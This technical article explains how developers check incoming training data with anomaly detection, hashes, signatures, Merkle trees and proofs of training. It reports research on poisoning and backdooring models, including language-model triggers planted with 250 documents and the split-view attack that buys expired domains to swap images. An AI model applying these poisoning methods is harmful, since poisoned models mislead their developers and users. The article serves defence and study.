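# Checking training data before use: statistical anomaly detection and cryptographic integrity checks

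## What can go wrong with incoming data, and what a check can see

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from its training data, and most developers keep collecting data long after the first release. The operator of a recommendation system may retrain it on yesterday's clicks, and the developer of a language model, a program that learns to write by predicting text, may add a new crawl of the web. Many developers therefore run automatic checks on each new batch of data to decide whether to accept it or hold it back. Integrity checks use cryptography to verify that the bytes received match those the source published. Statistical checks, such as anomaly detection, compare the content with what the developer expects such data to look like. The two types of check catch different faults, and some faults get past both.

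### From source to training

A batch is a set of records that arrive and are checked together, such as one day's data. The records come from a source such as a sensor, the logging code in a phone app or a person writing a web page. A publisher packages the records and posts them for others to download. The developer downloads the package into a holding area. At the next step, called ingestion, the developer accepts the batch into the store that feeds training. A training run may read from that store the same night, or months later and many times.

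Data should have to pass a check at ingestion. According to *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and with US and foreign cybersecurity agencies, the developer must make sure that third-party data is sound when it comes in, and then that nobody can tamper with it afterwards. A file that was sound at ingestion may have changed since, so its bytes are worth checking again just before training.

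A model trained on bad data can still score well on held-back data, the test developers use to decide whether to release it. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) explains why this test fails at Meta, where teams retrain models every few hours or days and often need longer than that to find and fix a bug. Its example is a release of the Facebook app in which the sound does not work. The news feed ranking gets worse at once, because the audio-related fields are wrong for everyone who updated. The model is then retrained on those wrong fields, so the ranking gets worse again when engineers repair the sound. The test misses this because the held-back examples probably come from the same day as the bad training data.

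A gate would have delayed one batch. Without it, the company trains a model, gets bad predictions for a period, investigates, and then has to train again. *Auto-Validate* (Song, 2021) describes a similar pattern in business reporting, where upstream feeds change unexpectedly, dependent applications break silently, and the repair is expensive.

### Four faults

The simplest problem is accidental corruption in transfer, such as when a dropped connection cuts off the last third of a file or a failing disk changes a few characters. A cryptographic hash can detect both. It is a short, fixed-length value computed from data in such a way that nobody can feasibly find different data with the same value. The developer computes the hash of the file that arrived and compares it with the one the publisher computed from the original. Counting the rows would also reveal the missing third, but not the changed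 characters.

A hash check can't detect errors that a bug in the software producing the data introduces before the data is hashed. The NSA gives the example of a field whose unit changes from miles to kilometres. The publisher hashes the faulty file without knowing about the error, the file arrives intact and the hashes match. Comparing today's hash with yesterday's doesn't help either, because every new batch has a different hash anyway. But the change multiplies each distance by about 1.6, so the average trip goes from 5 to 8, and a comparison with last week's data shows the jump immediately. Shankar and colleagues mention a cruder error, in which a broken logging routine fills a field with blanks or −1 until somebody repairs it.

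Someone may also replace a file after publication. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and if the owner of a domain lets it expire, the next buyer can serve different content from those addresses. If the publisher recorded a hash of the original file, the developer can detect the swap by comparing hashes, even if the new file looks normal. Without a recorded hash, the developer has to rely on statistical anomaly detection, which helps only if the new file looks unusual.

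Finally, the content can be bad from the moment the publisher posts it. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project that asks website owners to feed faulty code to AI companies' crawlers, with the declared aim of damaging the models that learn from it. It was too early to say how many owners would join, or whether AI companies could easily filter the code out. A hash comparison can't detect this code because nobody alters the page on its way to the developer, so the file will pass every check against a hash taken at publication. Many crawled pages have no hash to compare because, as NSA points out, no curator ever established an original version.

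| Fault | Hash comparison | Statistical check |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental corruption in transfer | Detects it, down to a single changed bit | Detects it only if the damage is extensive |
| Bug in the software that produces the data | Misses it if the publisher hashed the faulty output | Detects it if the bug shifts the values enough |
| File replaced after publication | Detects it if the hash dates from before the swap and the attacker could not change the hash too | Detects it only if the new content looks unusual |
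| Content poisoned before publication | Misses it | Detects it only if the poison looks unusual |

A hash comparison gives a yes-or-no result, while a statistical check measures how unusual the data is, and a person has to set the threshold for what counts as too unusual.

### Integrity, authenticity and quality

People use the word "integrity" for several things. The NSA uses the US intelligence community's definition, which covers trust in general, including where the data came from and whether it follows the organisation's rules. For data in transit, the definition narrows to the absence of unexpected changes. This narrow sense is the useful one for checking a download, where integrity means that the bytes are unchanged. Authenticity means that they come from the claimed source, and quality means that they are fit to train on.

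Suppose a letter that appears to be from an aunt contains a recipe for jam. It has integrity if nobody has changed the text since the sender sealed the envelope, and authenticity if the aunt really sent it. Whether the recipe makes edible jam is a question of quality. An unaltered letter may still be forged, and even if the aunt did send it, she may have written "salt" where she meant "sugar".

A matching hash shows that the data is the same as the data the hash was computed from. It does not by itself show who computed the hash, so an attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and its hash, and the check will still pass. Digital signatures address that problem, but neither tool shows whether the data is good. Publishers can now attach "content credentials" to a photograph, which are cryptographically secured notes on its origin and editing, but the NSA guidance warns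 that these do not tell a reader whether the content is true.

Data quality also depends on which model uses the data. Shankar and colleagues call a batch corrupted if a model retrained on it performs worse in the next period. By that definition, a field full of garbage does no harm if the model hardly relies on it, though the same batch could ruin a model that relies on that field heavily.

### Kinds of poisoning

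Data poisoning means planting or altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves as the attacker wants. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, counts Microsoft's chatbot Tay among the real-world cases. Tay was meant to learn language from its users, but it learned offensive statements from them. The survey distinguishes indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor poisoning.

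Indiscriminate poisoning makes the model worse at everything. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes an early example in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In 2008, researchers showed that training a spam filter on spam padded with ordinary words could make it throw out legitimate mail.

Targeted poisoning causes wrong results for particular inputs and leaves the rest unaffected. In *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) imagine a supplier's competitor flooding a customer with spam that contains the supplier's name. The customer's spam filter learns to associate the name with spam and sends the supplier's promotions to the junk folder, while other mail arrives as before.

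A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. In the best-known demonstration, the trigger was a yellow sticker. The poisoned model identified ordinary traffic signs correctly but mistook a stop sign with the sticker for a speed-limit sign.

The kinds of poisoning differ in how easily a developer would notice them after training. Indiscriminate poisoning usually lowers the standard accuracy figures, as NIST observes. Targeted poisoning and backdoors leave them more or less intact. An attack can also work with very little bad data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch. With 250 poisoned documents in the training data, models of every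 size produced gibberish when the trigger appeared and normal text otherwise; 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. In a related experiment, further training on clean data weakened a backdoor only slowly. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that behaviour planted in the data for a model's initial training survived the clean training that followed, and that capability tests on clean inputs did not reveal it.

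The case for catching faults early is stronger for poison than for bugs. A developer who discovers a bug can fix the field and retrain, but one who discovers poison may hope to avoid retraining by "unlearning", a family of methods that adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain examples. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this in 2025 under favourable conditions, giving the methods only poisoned examples to remove. According to *Position* (2026), a critique of how loosely researchers use the term "unlearning", the methods often failed across several types of attack and several model designs. *The Unseen Threat* (2026), describing the same work, notes that a model retrained on the clean data alone did not show the backdoor.

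Developers will rarely have the full list of poisoned examples. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods start to degrade rapidly when less than 80% of those examples are identified. Retraining may not fix the model either, because the unidentified poison is still in the data. The method in *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) nearly eliminated backdoors with little damage to the model's usefulness and without access to the original training data. However, it needs a small set of samples with the suspected kind of corruption, so someone must first suspect the right kind.

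### Looking different, and being wrong about it

Every statistical check needs reference data, which is earlier or trusted data to compare the new data with. A shopkeeper does this informally when judging this Saturday's takings against those of previous Saturdays.

The comparison assumes that harmful data looks different from good data. NIST states this assumption for data sanitization, the removal of suspicious examples before training, which relies on poisoned samples being "typically different" from regular ones. The NSA guidance assumes something similar about whole batches, treating slow changes as a probable sign of natural drift and abrupt ones as a probable sign of an attack. The assumption is fairly safe for bugs, which aren't designed to avoid detection. Attackers, however, have a reason to hide their changes, and whether they can make poisoned data look ordinary and still have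 it work has to be tested by experiment. Unusual data can also be harmless, as with Black Friday sales figures, which are very unusual but valid.

A statistical check can therefore miss bad data or flag good data, and describing these mistakes takes more than one number. Suppose the residents of a block of flats cook 1,000 dinners and 10 catch fire. The smoke alarm sounds for 9 of the fires and for 50 of the 990 harmless dinners. Its true positive rate, the share of bad cases that it flags, is 9 out of 10, or 90%. Its false positive rate, the share of good cases that it flags, is 50 out of 990, or about 5%. Although both rates look respectable, its precision, the share of alarms that are right, is only 9 out of 59, or about 15%.

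The same arithmetic applies to batches. Let yᵢ be 1 if the batch of day i is bad and 0 if it is good, and let aᵢ be 1 if the check raised an alarm that day and 0 if it did not. Then, in the form that Shankar and colleagues use:

precision = Σ yᵢaᵢ / Σ aᵢ

recall = Σ yᵢaᵢ / Σ yᵢ

Recall is another name for the true positive rate. Precision depends heavily on how rare the bad cases are, which is a problem when looking for poison. In the experiment with 250 documents, poison made up 0.00016% of the data. If a filter flagged all of that poison and wrongly flagged just 1% of the clean text, about one part in 6,250 of the flagged text would be poison.

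Low precision also burdens the people who receive the alerts. Engineers at Meta at one time received an alert whenever the share of filled-in values in a field fell by more than 30%, but they silenced the alerts because there were too many false alarms. Some found that tuning the threshold by hand improved precision, but this took a great deal of effort and they eventually abandoned the method. Blocking every doubtful batch would not have worked either, because a model that never gets new data goes stale.

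## Hashes, signatures and Merkle trees: proving that data has not changed

A publisher can let others check a dataset by running every file through a hash function and publishing a manifest that lists each file with its hash. A developer downloads the files and the manifest, runs the same function on the files, and compares the results with the list. If a hash differs, the developer usually deletes that file and downloads it again, then investigates if the second copy also fails.

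The developer has to check the received files against the list and the list against the received files. The first check finds unlisted files before the developer trains on them, and the second finds missing files.

SHA-256, the usual choice of hash function, turns an input of any length into 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), a paper on checking datasets and models as they load, describes how such a function cuts the input into blocks and combines each block in turn with the result so far. A change to any block therefore affects the final hash. One altered letter in a terabyte of text changes about half of the 256 bits, so the hashes of two nearly identical files look unrelated. The developer learns that the files differ, but not where or by how much.

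### Why nobody can fake a match

There are far more possible files than possible hashes, so some different files must share a hash. The check works because nobody can find such files. NIST's *Hash Functions* lists the properties an approved function should have. Preimage resistance means that someone with only a hash cannot find an input that produces it. Second-preimage resistance means that someone with a file cannot find a different file with the same hash. Collision resistance means that nobody can find two different inputs that share a hash, even when free to choose both.

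The hash function property that matters depends on who might cheat. An outsider who wants to swap a published file needs a replacement with the same hash as the original, and second-preimage resistance prevents that. A dishonest publisher can write a clean version and a poisoned version before announcing any hash, and only collision resistance prevents the publisher from making both versions have the same hash.

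Collisions are much easier to find than a match for an existing value. With an n-bit hash, each attempt to match an existing value succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the search takes about 2ⁿ attempts. For a collision, any matching pair will do. After k attempts there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, or roughly k²/2, and a match becomes likely once that number approaches 2ⁿ, which happens when k is around 2^(n/2). The same reasoning explains the birthday problem, in which a class of 23 children contains 253 pairs and the chance that two share a birthday is about one half.

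For SHA-256, the collision search takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that tried a billion billion inputs a second would need about 11 trillion years. Matching an existing hash is harder still. NIST's formula gives a lower estimate for longer files, but a one-terabyte file would still take about 2²²² attempts.

MD5, an older function that some data tools still use, has no such margin. Its hashes are 128 bits long, so finding a collision should take about 2⁶⁴ attempts, but cryptographers have found faster methods. Turner and Chen (2011), in *Updated Security Considerations for the MD5 Message-Digest and the HMAC-MD5 Algorithms*, cite one that takes ten seconds or less on a Pentium 4, a desktop processor that was already old at the time. Finding data that matches an existing MD5 hash is much harder, and the best attack they cite still needs about 2¹²³ steps.

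MD5 therefore still protects a file that an honest publisher hashed, but it fails when the attacker can write both versions. A contributor could submit a harmless file for review and later deliver a harmful one with the same hash. Turner and Chen accept MD5 where it guards only against errors, and rule it out for digital signatures. When SHA-1, another old hash function, began to weaken in 2005, NIST similarly judged that the danger lay mainly in cases where one party prepares a message and another signs it.

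### Signatures and public logs

An intruder who controls the download page can replace the manifest along with the data, so a manifest stored there can only be relied on to detect accidental changes. Fetching the manifest from a different site helps, since the intruder then has to break into both sites.

A digital signature is a better fix. The publisher keeps a secret number, the private key, and gives out a matching public key. Signing software combines the private key with the hash of the manifest to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the manifest. The intruder can still replace the files and the manifest, but can't sign the new manifest without the private key. One signature is enough for a dataset of any size, because the signed manifest lists the hash of every file.

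The developer still has to know whose public key it is. An intruder could post a new key with a new signature, so a key from the download page gives no more protection than a hash from the same page. Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software, ties signatures to login accounts instead. The signer logs in, and the signature file contains the signed hashes and a certificate for the signer's identity. With the tool announced in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the developer specifies the expected signer's identity, and the tool rejects a valid signature from anyone else.

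Sigstore also records each signing event in a transparency log, which is a public list. The operator can add entries, but nobody can change or remove one unnoticed. According to the documentation of *model-signing 1.1.1*, the verifying software checks for proof that the signature is in the log. A publisher can monitor the log for signatures in its name that it didn't make. A publisher who wants to send one customer a doctored version must also sign that version publicly, where others may notice the two versions and question why both exist.

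*Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (Ali and Cassioli, 2026) uses a public blockchain for the same purpose, which avoids relying on a log operator but adds a fee for each entry. Anyone can register any hash there, so an entry proves only that some account registered that hash at that time. The developer therefore has to get the publisher's account address elsewhere, for instance from the organisation's website.

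These methods do little against a thief who has the private key, because the thief can sign a poisoned dataset and it will pass the check. Ali and Cassioli assume that nobody steals the key, and Gan and Ghodsi assume that the signing side is secure. A public log gives the owner a chance to discover the theft if someone monitors it.

A dishonest signer doesn't need to steal anything. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, who sabotaged the company's models. An insider like that may be authorized to sign data, and the signature will be valid. But it still identifies who signed. The NSA guidance recommends that whoever revises a dataset sign the revision, which narrows the search when something turns out to be wrong.

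A sufficiently large quantum computer would break the signature schemes in common use. Dahme (2025) points out in *Poisoned Acoustics* that an attacker could collect signed manifests now and forge histories for the data once such a machine exists. Models and their records may stay in use for a decade or more, so the NSA already recommends quantum-resistant signatures for training data; SHA-256 does not need to be replaced.

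### A Merkle tree over eight shards

A developer with a single hash for a whole dataset has to read all of the data to check any part of it. A Merkle tree lets the developer check one part without reading the rest. Suppose a publisher splits a dataset into eight files, or shards, D1 to D8. The publisher hashes each shard to get h1 to h8, joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains.

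```
                      root
            h1234              h5678
         h12     h34        h56     h78
        h1  h2  h3  h4     h5  h6  h7  h8
```

For example, h56 = H(h5 ‖ h6), where H is SHA-256 and ‖ means writing one value after the other. The tree contains 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 hashes, and the publisher signs only the root.

Suppose somebody edits one record in D6. This changes h6, and therefore h56, h5678 and the root. The other 11 hashes stay the same. A developer who has both the old and new trees can start at the root and follow the differences down to D6 without comparing the rest.

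The tree also lets a developer who has received only D6 check that it belongs to the signed dataset. The publisher sends three hashes, h5, h78 and h1234. The developer then computes:

h6 = H(D6)

h56 = H(h5 ‖ h6)

h5678 = H(h56 ‖ h78)

root = H(h1234 ‖ h5678)

If the result equals the signed root, D6 is genuine. Each hash from the publisher covers all the shards on the other side of one fork, and there are three forks between a shard and the root because 8 = 2³. Checking one shard in a million takes only twenty hashes, or 640 bytes, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The same method is used to prove that a transparency log contains an entry.

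Ali and Cassioli put the word "leaf" or "node" in front of each value before hashing it. Without such labels, someone could present the pair h5 ‖ h6 as a data file, and its hash would match h56 in the tree. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, follow the common practice of duplicating the last hash whenever a level has an odd number of them. A dataset of three documents then has the same root as one that also includes a second copy of the third document. To distinguish these datasets, the hash should also cover each document's position or the total count.

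The publisher can choose how finely to divide the data. Ali and Cassioli give every cell of a table its own leaf, bound to its column name and row number. In their tests this identified the exact cell that had changed, whereas a tree built on rows left up to 30 cells to inspect. The cell-level tree was slower, taking 195 milliseconds instead of 7 for a table of 50 rows and 30 columns. In their example, the extra time might be justified when a company has already trained a model on a partner's dataset and then finds that the root doesn't match. If only two labels differ, minor retraining is enough, but if thousands differ, the company needs to investigate fully. To find the differences, it needs an authentic copy as well as the altered one, because the root alone shows only that something changed.

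### Hashing and signing in practice

Many developers already use hashes without thinking of them as a security measure. Croissant, a standard format for describing machine-learning datasets, has a field for each file's SHA-256 hash. Git, the usual version-control tool for code, handles very large files poorly, so dataset tools keep the data elsewhere. DataLad stores only the hash of a large file in Git, according to the DataLad Handbook's *Reproducible machine learning analyses*. DVC, a similar tool, names each stored file after its hash, which DVC's *Internal Directories and Files* describes as "usually MD5". MD5 is fine for detecting that a colleague overwrote a file, but a team that uses files from strangers would do well to keep SHA-256 hashes as well.

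Signing has advanced faster for models than for datasets. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) observed that the big model-sharing sites gave no indication that an uploaded model was the one its makers had trained. Google (2025) announced version 1.0 of a model-signing library in April, and *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented a common format in June. NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle had adopted the format by July, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025).

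Google listed datasets only as a future goal, but there is no technical obstacle to including them, since a manifest can list text files as easily as model files. A SciPy talk that same July, *From Model to Trust* (2025), extended the method to datasets. Sharif has since proposed an internet standard for signed statements that would cover everything from the training data to the model's individual answers, but the proposal is one person's draft.

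Computing time is a more serious obstacle. Gan and Ghodsi report that an ordinary processor needs up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a language model from 2019 with 1.6 billion parameters. At that rate, about a third of a gigabyte per second, hashing ten terabytes of text would take more than eight hours. Several processors can share the work because each file has its own hash, but checking the data before every training run still takes a noticeable amount of computation.

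Their system, Sentry, moves the hashing to the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the training. Doing so raises a problem of order. Training software shuffles the examples and often mixes several publishers' data, while an ordinary hash of a whole file depends on the order of its contents. Sentry therefore uses a lattice hash, which hashes each example separately and adds up the results:

LtHash(M₁, …, Mₖ) = h(M₁) + … + h(Mₖ) mod q

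Here each h(M) is a list of numbers, and "mod q" means that each number in the sum is replaced by its remainder after division by q. The sum is the same whatever order the examples are added in, and a publisher who removes one example can subtract its hash instead of recomputing the whole sum. Sentry keeps a running sum for each publisher as the examples arrive, then compares it with the sum that the publisher signed. An attacker who changes many examples at once can look for changes that cancel out, so the sums need to be much longer than ordinary hashes to be equally secure.

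Gan and Ghodsi tested Sentry on 50,000 small images and 40,000 short texts. When an ordinary processor ran the checks, authentication took 41% of preparation time for the images and 76% for the texts. Sentry cut these shares to 13% and 5%. Overall preparation was up to 27 times faster for images and 10 times faster for text, partly because other work, such as resizing the images, also moved to the GPU. Increasing the number of publishers from one to 128 added only 15% to authentication time. These results are encouraging, but the images total about 150 megabytes, while the training data of a large language model runs to many terabytes.

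### Data that changes after the check

If a developer verifies a download in March and trains on it in June, anyone with write access to the storage has three months to change the data. Datasets that are only lists of web addresses have a similar gap.

Gan and Ghodsi recommend checking the data before every use for this reason, and Sentry narrows the gap further by hashing the data after it has reached the GPU's memory. But the running sum is complete only after the last example has gone through, and by then the model has trained on every example once. If the sum doesn't match, the developer has to discard the model. This is much better than releasing it, but it wastes computation that rejecting the file before training would have saved.

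The developer can also sign the data at ingestion, as the NSA guidance recommends. Crawled web pages usually arrive without a publisher's hash, so signing them gives the developer a fixed version to compare later copies with. The guidance also recommends storing each permanently edited item, such as a cropped image, as a new entry with a note of the change, and leaving the original unaltered. Every legitimate change then has a record, so any unrecorded difference is suspicious.

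### Labels and code that nobody hashed

A manifest can reveal changes only to the data it covers. Dahme trained a model to recognise vehicles from about 9,600 sound clips recorded at intersections in Melbourne, then relabelled 48 truck clips as cars. The recordings did not change, so a manifest of the sound files would still have matched. The retrained model mistook about 96% of the trucks in the test data for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks make up less than 3% of the clips, so getting every truck wrong would lower accuracy by less than three points. The change was perhaps larger than 48 clips out of 9,600 suggests, since the training data contained only about 182 truck clips and Dahme relabelled a quarter of them.

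Dahme's remedy is a Merkle tree in which each leaf covers everything that belongs to one example:

leaf = SHA-256(identifier ‖ label ‖ hash of the sound file ‖ hash of the features)

The features the model learns from are spectrograms, which the preprocessing code computes as pictures of the sound. Changing one label changes the root, so the training program stops before it loads any data. The fields need fixed lengths or separators, because otherwise identifier 1 with label 23 would look the same as identifier 12 with label 3.

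The root can only reveal changes made after the developer computes it. Dahme computes it after generating the features, so it would include any label altered earlier. To cover the earlier stages, Dahme proposes signing each one's output before the next stage uses it. The signatures would expose a change made between two stages, but not labels that a labelling company flipped before signing them, even though Dahme counts a compromised labelling company among the possible attackers.

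Code needs checking as much as labels do. If someone alters the program that turns recordings into spectrograms, every raw file will still match its hash, but the model will learn from altered spectrograms. The file that lists which examples are for training and which are for testing is also easy to tamper with. A careful developer hashes the programs and their settings too, and records which version produced which output.

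### Harmless changes that fail the check

Hash checks also raise false alarms. Opening a table in a spreadsheet program and saving it again may change the line endings or number formatting, which produces a completely different hash. A lossless image format can also store identical pixels as different bytes.

Converting data into a standard form before hashing it can prevent differences in encoding from changing the hash. Gan and Ghodsi hash an image's pixel values instead of the compressed file, so the hash stays the same if the image is saved with a different lossless compression. This doesn't help with formats such as JPEG, because saving an image again usually alters the pixels slightly. Xu and colleagues write a small model's parameters in a fixed field order and round the numbers to eight decimal places before hashing them.

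Every such rule also gives an attacker some freedom, because the check can't detect differences that the standard form removes. Rounding to eight decimals is unlikely to hide anything that matters, but ignoring capital letters or invisible characters in text might, since a backdoor's trigger could consist of those. It is safest to train on the standard form, so that anything the hash ignores never reaches the model.

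No format protects against poison that was in the data before the publisher computed the hash. But once someone discovers the poison, the developer can use the recorded hashes to look up which models trained on that version of the data.

### Proving which data a model learned from

Even a perfect record of a dataset doesn't show that a developer trained on it. A company could publish the Merkle root of a clean dataset and secretly train on another. Researchers are trying to make it possible to prove which dataset was used through zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs.

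In a proof of training, the developer first commits to a dataset, for example by publishing its Merkle root, and then proves that each update of the model followed the declared procedure on that data. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) include the data sources, preprocessing and licences in the commitment, and merge the proofs of all the steps into one that a recipient can verify in under 200 milliseconds. With ZkAudit, a system covered in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), an auditor can later request the result of a calculation on the committed data and model, with a proof that the result is correct. An auditor could presumably use this to check whether the data contains a document later found to be poisoned.

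Producing a proof takes much longer than verifying it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that one system takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove a single fine-tuning step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that speed, proving a 1,000-step run that takes a few minutes would take 34 to 69 hours. These figures cover only a light form of fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model fixed. Akgül and colleagues report a faster 17 to 31 seconds per step, but Xia and colleagues note that they don't give the size of the model. Much of the proving time is needed because the proof has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation, using exact arithmetic on large whole numbers, for which AI chips are poorly suited.

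Proving a large language model's entire training process is not yet feasible. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, call it "prohibitively expensive", and cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes per training step for a modest image-recognition network. Their easier alternative has the developer commit to the finished model before an auditor picks some test texts, then prove how well the committed model does on them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations takes 131 seconds, however long the training lasted. The method prevents a developer from swapping in a better model for the test, but it doesn't show what data the model learned from.

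A full proof of training does not show that the data was good either. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) explicitly makes the usual assumption that someone has already authenticated the dataset, and its method does not cover a developer who can freely choose or forge the data.

Methods that need less computation require more trust or more openness. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area and certify which code ran there, which is fast but requires trusting the chip's manufacturer. Another option is to repeat part of the training. In *OVIG* (2026), the developer publishes the Merkle roots of the dataset and the starting model, and fixes the order of the examples and all the random choices in advance. A committee can then rerun a stretch of the training and compare the results. The committee needs the data and the starting model, which are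 both public in OVIG, so the method does not suit a developer who keeps the training data secret.

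## Datasets published as lists of web addresses

A manifest is easy to use when the publisher also supplies the files, but publishers of the largest image datasets supply only a list of web addresses. Each developer then downloads the images from those addresses, often years after the publisher looked at them.

Developers use these datasets to train models that connect pictures with words, such as image generators. Each row contains the address of an image and a caption, usually taken from the web page's code. The best-known dataset of this type, LAION-5B, has more than five billion rows. Its images take up several hundred terabytes, according to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023).

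Ownership and privacy, as well as storage, are obstacles to distributing the images, which belong to other people and sometimes show private individuals. LAION, the nonprofit that compiled LAION-5B, does not host any images, and its *Questions, answered* says that any version containing images is somebody else's reconstruction. *UMAMI* (2026), which describes a much smaller dataset about food, reports that the original licences allowed only 2,040 of its 20,492 images to be passed on. The same problem affects text. In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) processed 122 million documents from German academic websites but released only an index, because European law is less clear about redistributing a collection than about mining it.

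### What an old address returns

Many of the addresses stop working. In August 2026, Idahl and colleagues tried to download a sample of their own documents again and got only 36% of the web pages and 40% of the PDFs. Older pages were much less likely to survive, with 75% of those from June 2025 still available but only 19% of those from February 2013. Images may last somewhat better. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports that 76.1% of 372 million addresses from DataComp, an image dataset released in 2023, still returned a file.

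A web address may return something other than the original file. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) examines web pages that AI systems had cited as sources when answering experts' questions. Judging by the status codes that web servers returned, 11.8% of the addresses were dead. The share rose to 16.0% after counting addresses that returned error messages, substitute pages or "this domain is for sale" notices with 200 OK, the code for a successful request. *Theia* (2026), which rebuilt part of a photo dataset from its addresses, had to guard against error pages disguised as images.

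Nobody intends harm in these cases, but they show that whoever currently controls a web address decides what the developer receives, regardless of what the publisher saw there earlier.

### Split-view poisoning

In split-view poisoning, an attacker exploits the time between the publisher listing an address and users downloading from it. The publisher sees a harmless image at an address and adds the address to the list. The attacker later gains control of the address and serves a different image to everyone who then downloads the dataset. The list doesn't change, so a signature on it remains valid.

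An attacker can do this cheaply by registering expired domains, because whoever registers a domain controls every image address under it. Carlini and colleagues measured how much of ten datasets an attacker could take over in this way. They looked up every domain in May and August 2022, using two data centres, and counted a domain as expired if all the lookups failed. They then checked which of these were for sale. The table gives their results for six datasets; the last two columns are minimum figures.

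| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

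An attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000, for $60 a year. Older datasets are generally more exposed, but new ones are also at risk. COYO-700M came out while the study was under way, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, long enough for some of the domains collected early on to expire.

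The attack affects only people who download the images after an attacker buys the domain, so Carlini and colleagues checked whether people were still downloading them. They bought six expired domains from each dataset, answered every image request with "not found" and logged the visitors. Because ordinary web crawlers also visit such domains, the researchers counted a download only if one visitor requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on the purchased domains and those images made up at least half of the visitor's requests there. By this strict count, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads.

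An attacker who controls 0.01% of the images can make a model misidentify chosen pictures, even without changing any captions. Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M, using only images on domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000. For each of ten target pictures, they replaced 1,000 images, about 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on the result. The model mistook six of the ten pictures for the intended wrong object. In a second test, a filter for sexual content that relies on this type of model wrongly flagged about nine out of ten harmless pictures.

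The researchers found no evidence that anyone had carried out the attack. They searched for domains that had changed owner since each dataset's release and now served different images. They found one in Conceptual Captions, owned by a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement, and none in LAION-400M. The search was limited because the researchers no longer had the original LAION files and had to compare numerical summaries of the images. They also examined only a few thousand of the millions of domains with changed images, and the search ended in 2022, before the study publicized the attack.

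### Hashing the image, not the address

To defend against this, the publisher computes the SHA-256 hash h = H(x) of each image x at collection and adds h to the image's row. The developer downloads x′ from the same address and keeps it only if H(x′) = h. The hash must date from before the attack, and the developer needs an authentic copy of the list, as with any manifest.

The programme committee that accepted the study for a security conference objected that the attack works only on datasets without standard integrity protection. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked it. Three more large datasets appeared without hashes after the researchers first posted their paper.

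Some publishers did provide hashes, but didn't compute them from the images. One version of LAION-5B came with a hash for every row, computed from the text of the address and the caption. These hashes would reveal a change to the list, but an attacker can change the image the server sends without changing the list or its hashes.

PubFig and FaceScrub, two datasets of celebrity faces, included image hashes but had no official download program, so people wrote their own. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular programs for each dataset and found only one for each that could check the hashes. The FaceScrub program checked them automatically, while the PubFig program checked them only if the user ran a separate script.

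After the researchers contacted them, the publishers of Conceptual Captions 3M, its larger successor Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B added SHA-256 hashes of the images. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program which made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) included a SHA-256 hash for each of the 12.8 billion images in their CommonPool dataset, and gave data poisoning as the reason.

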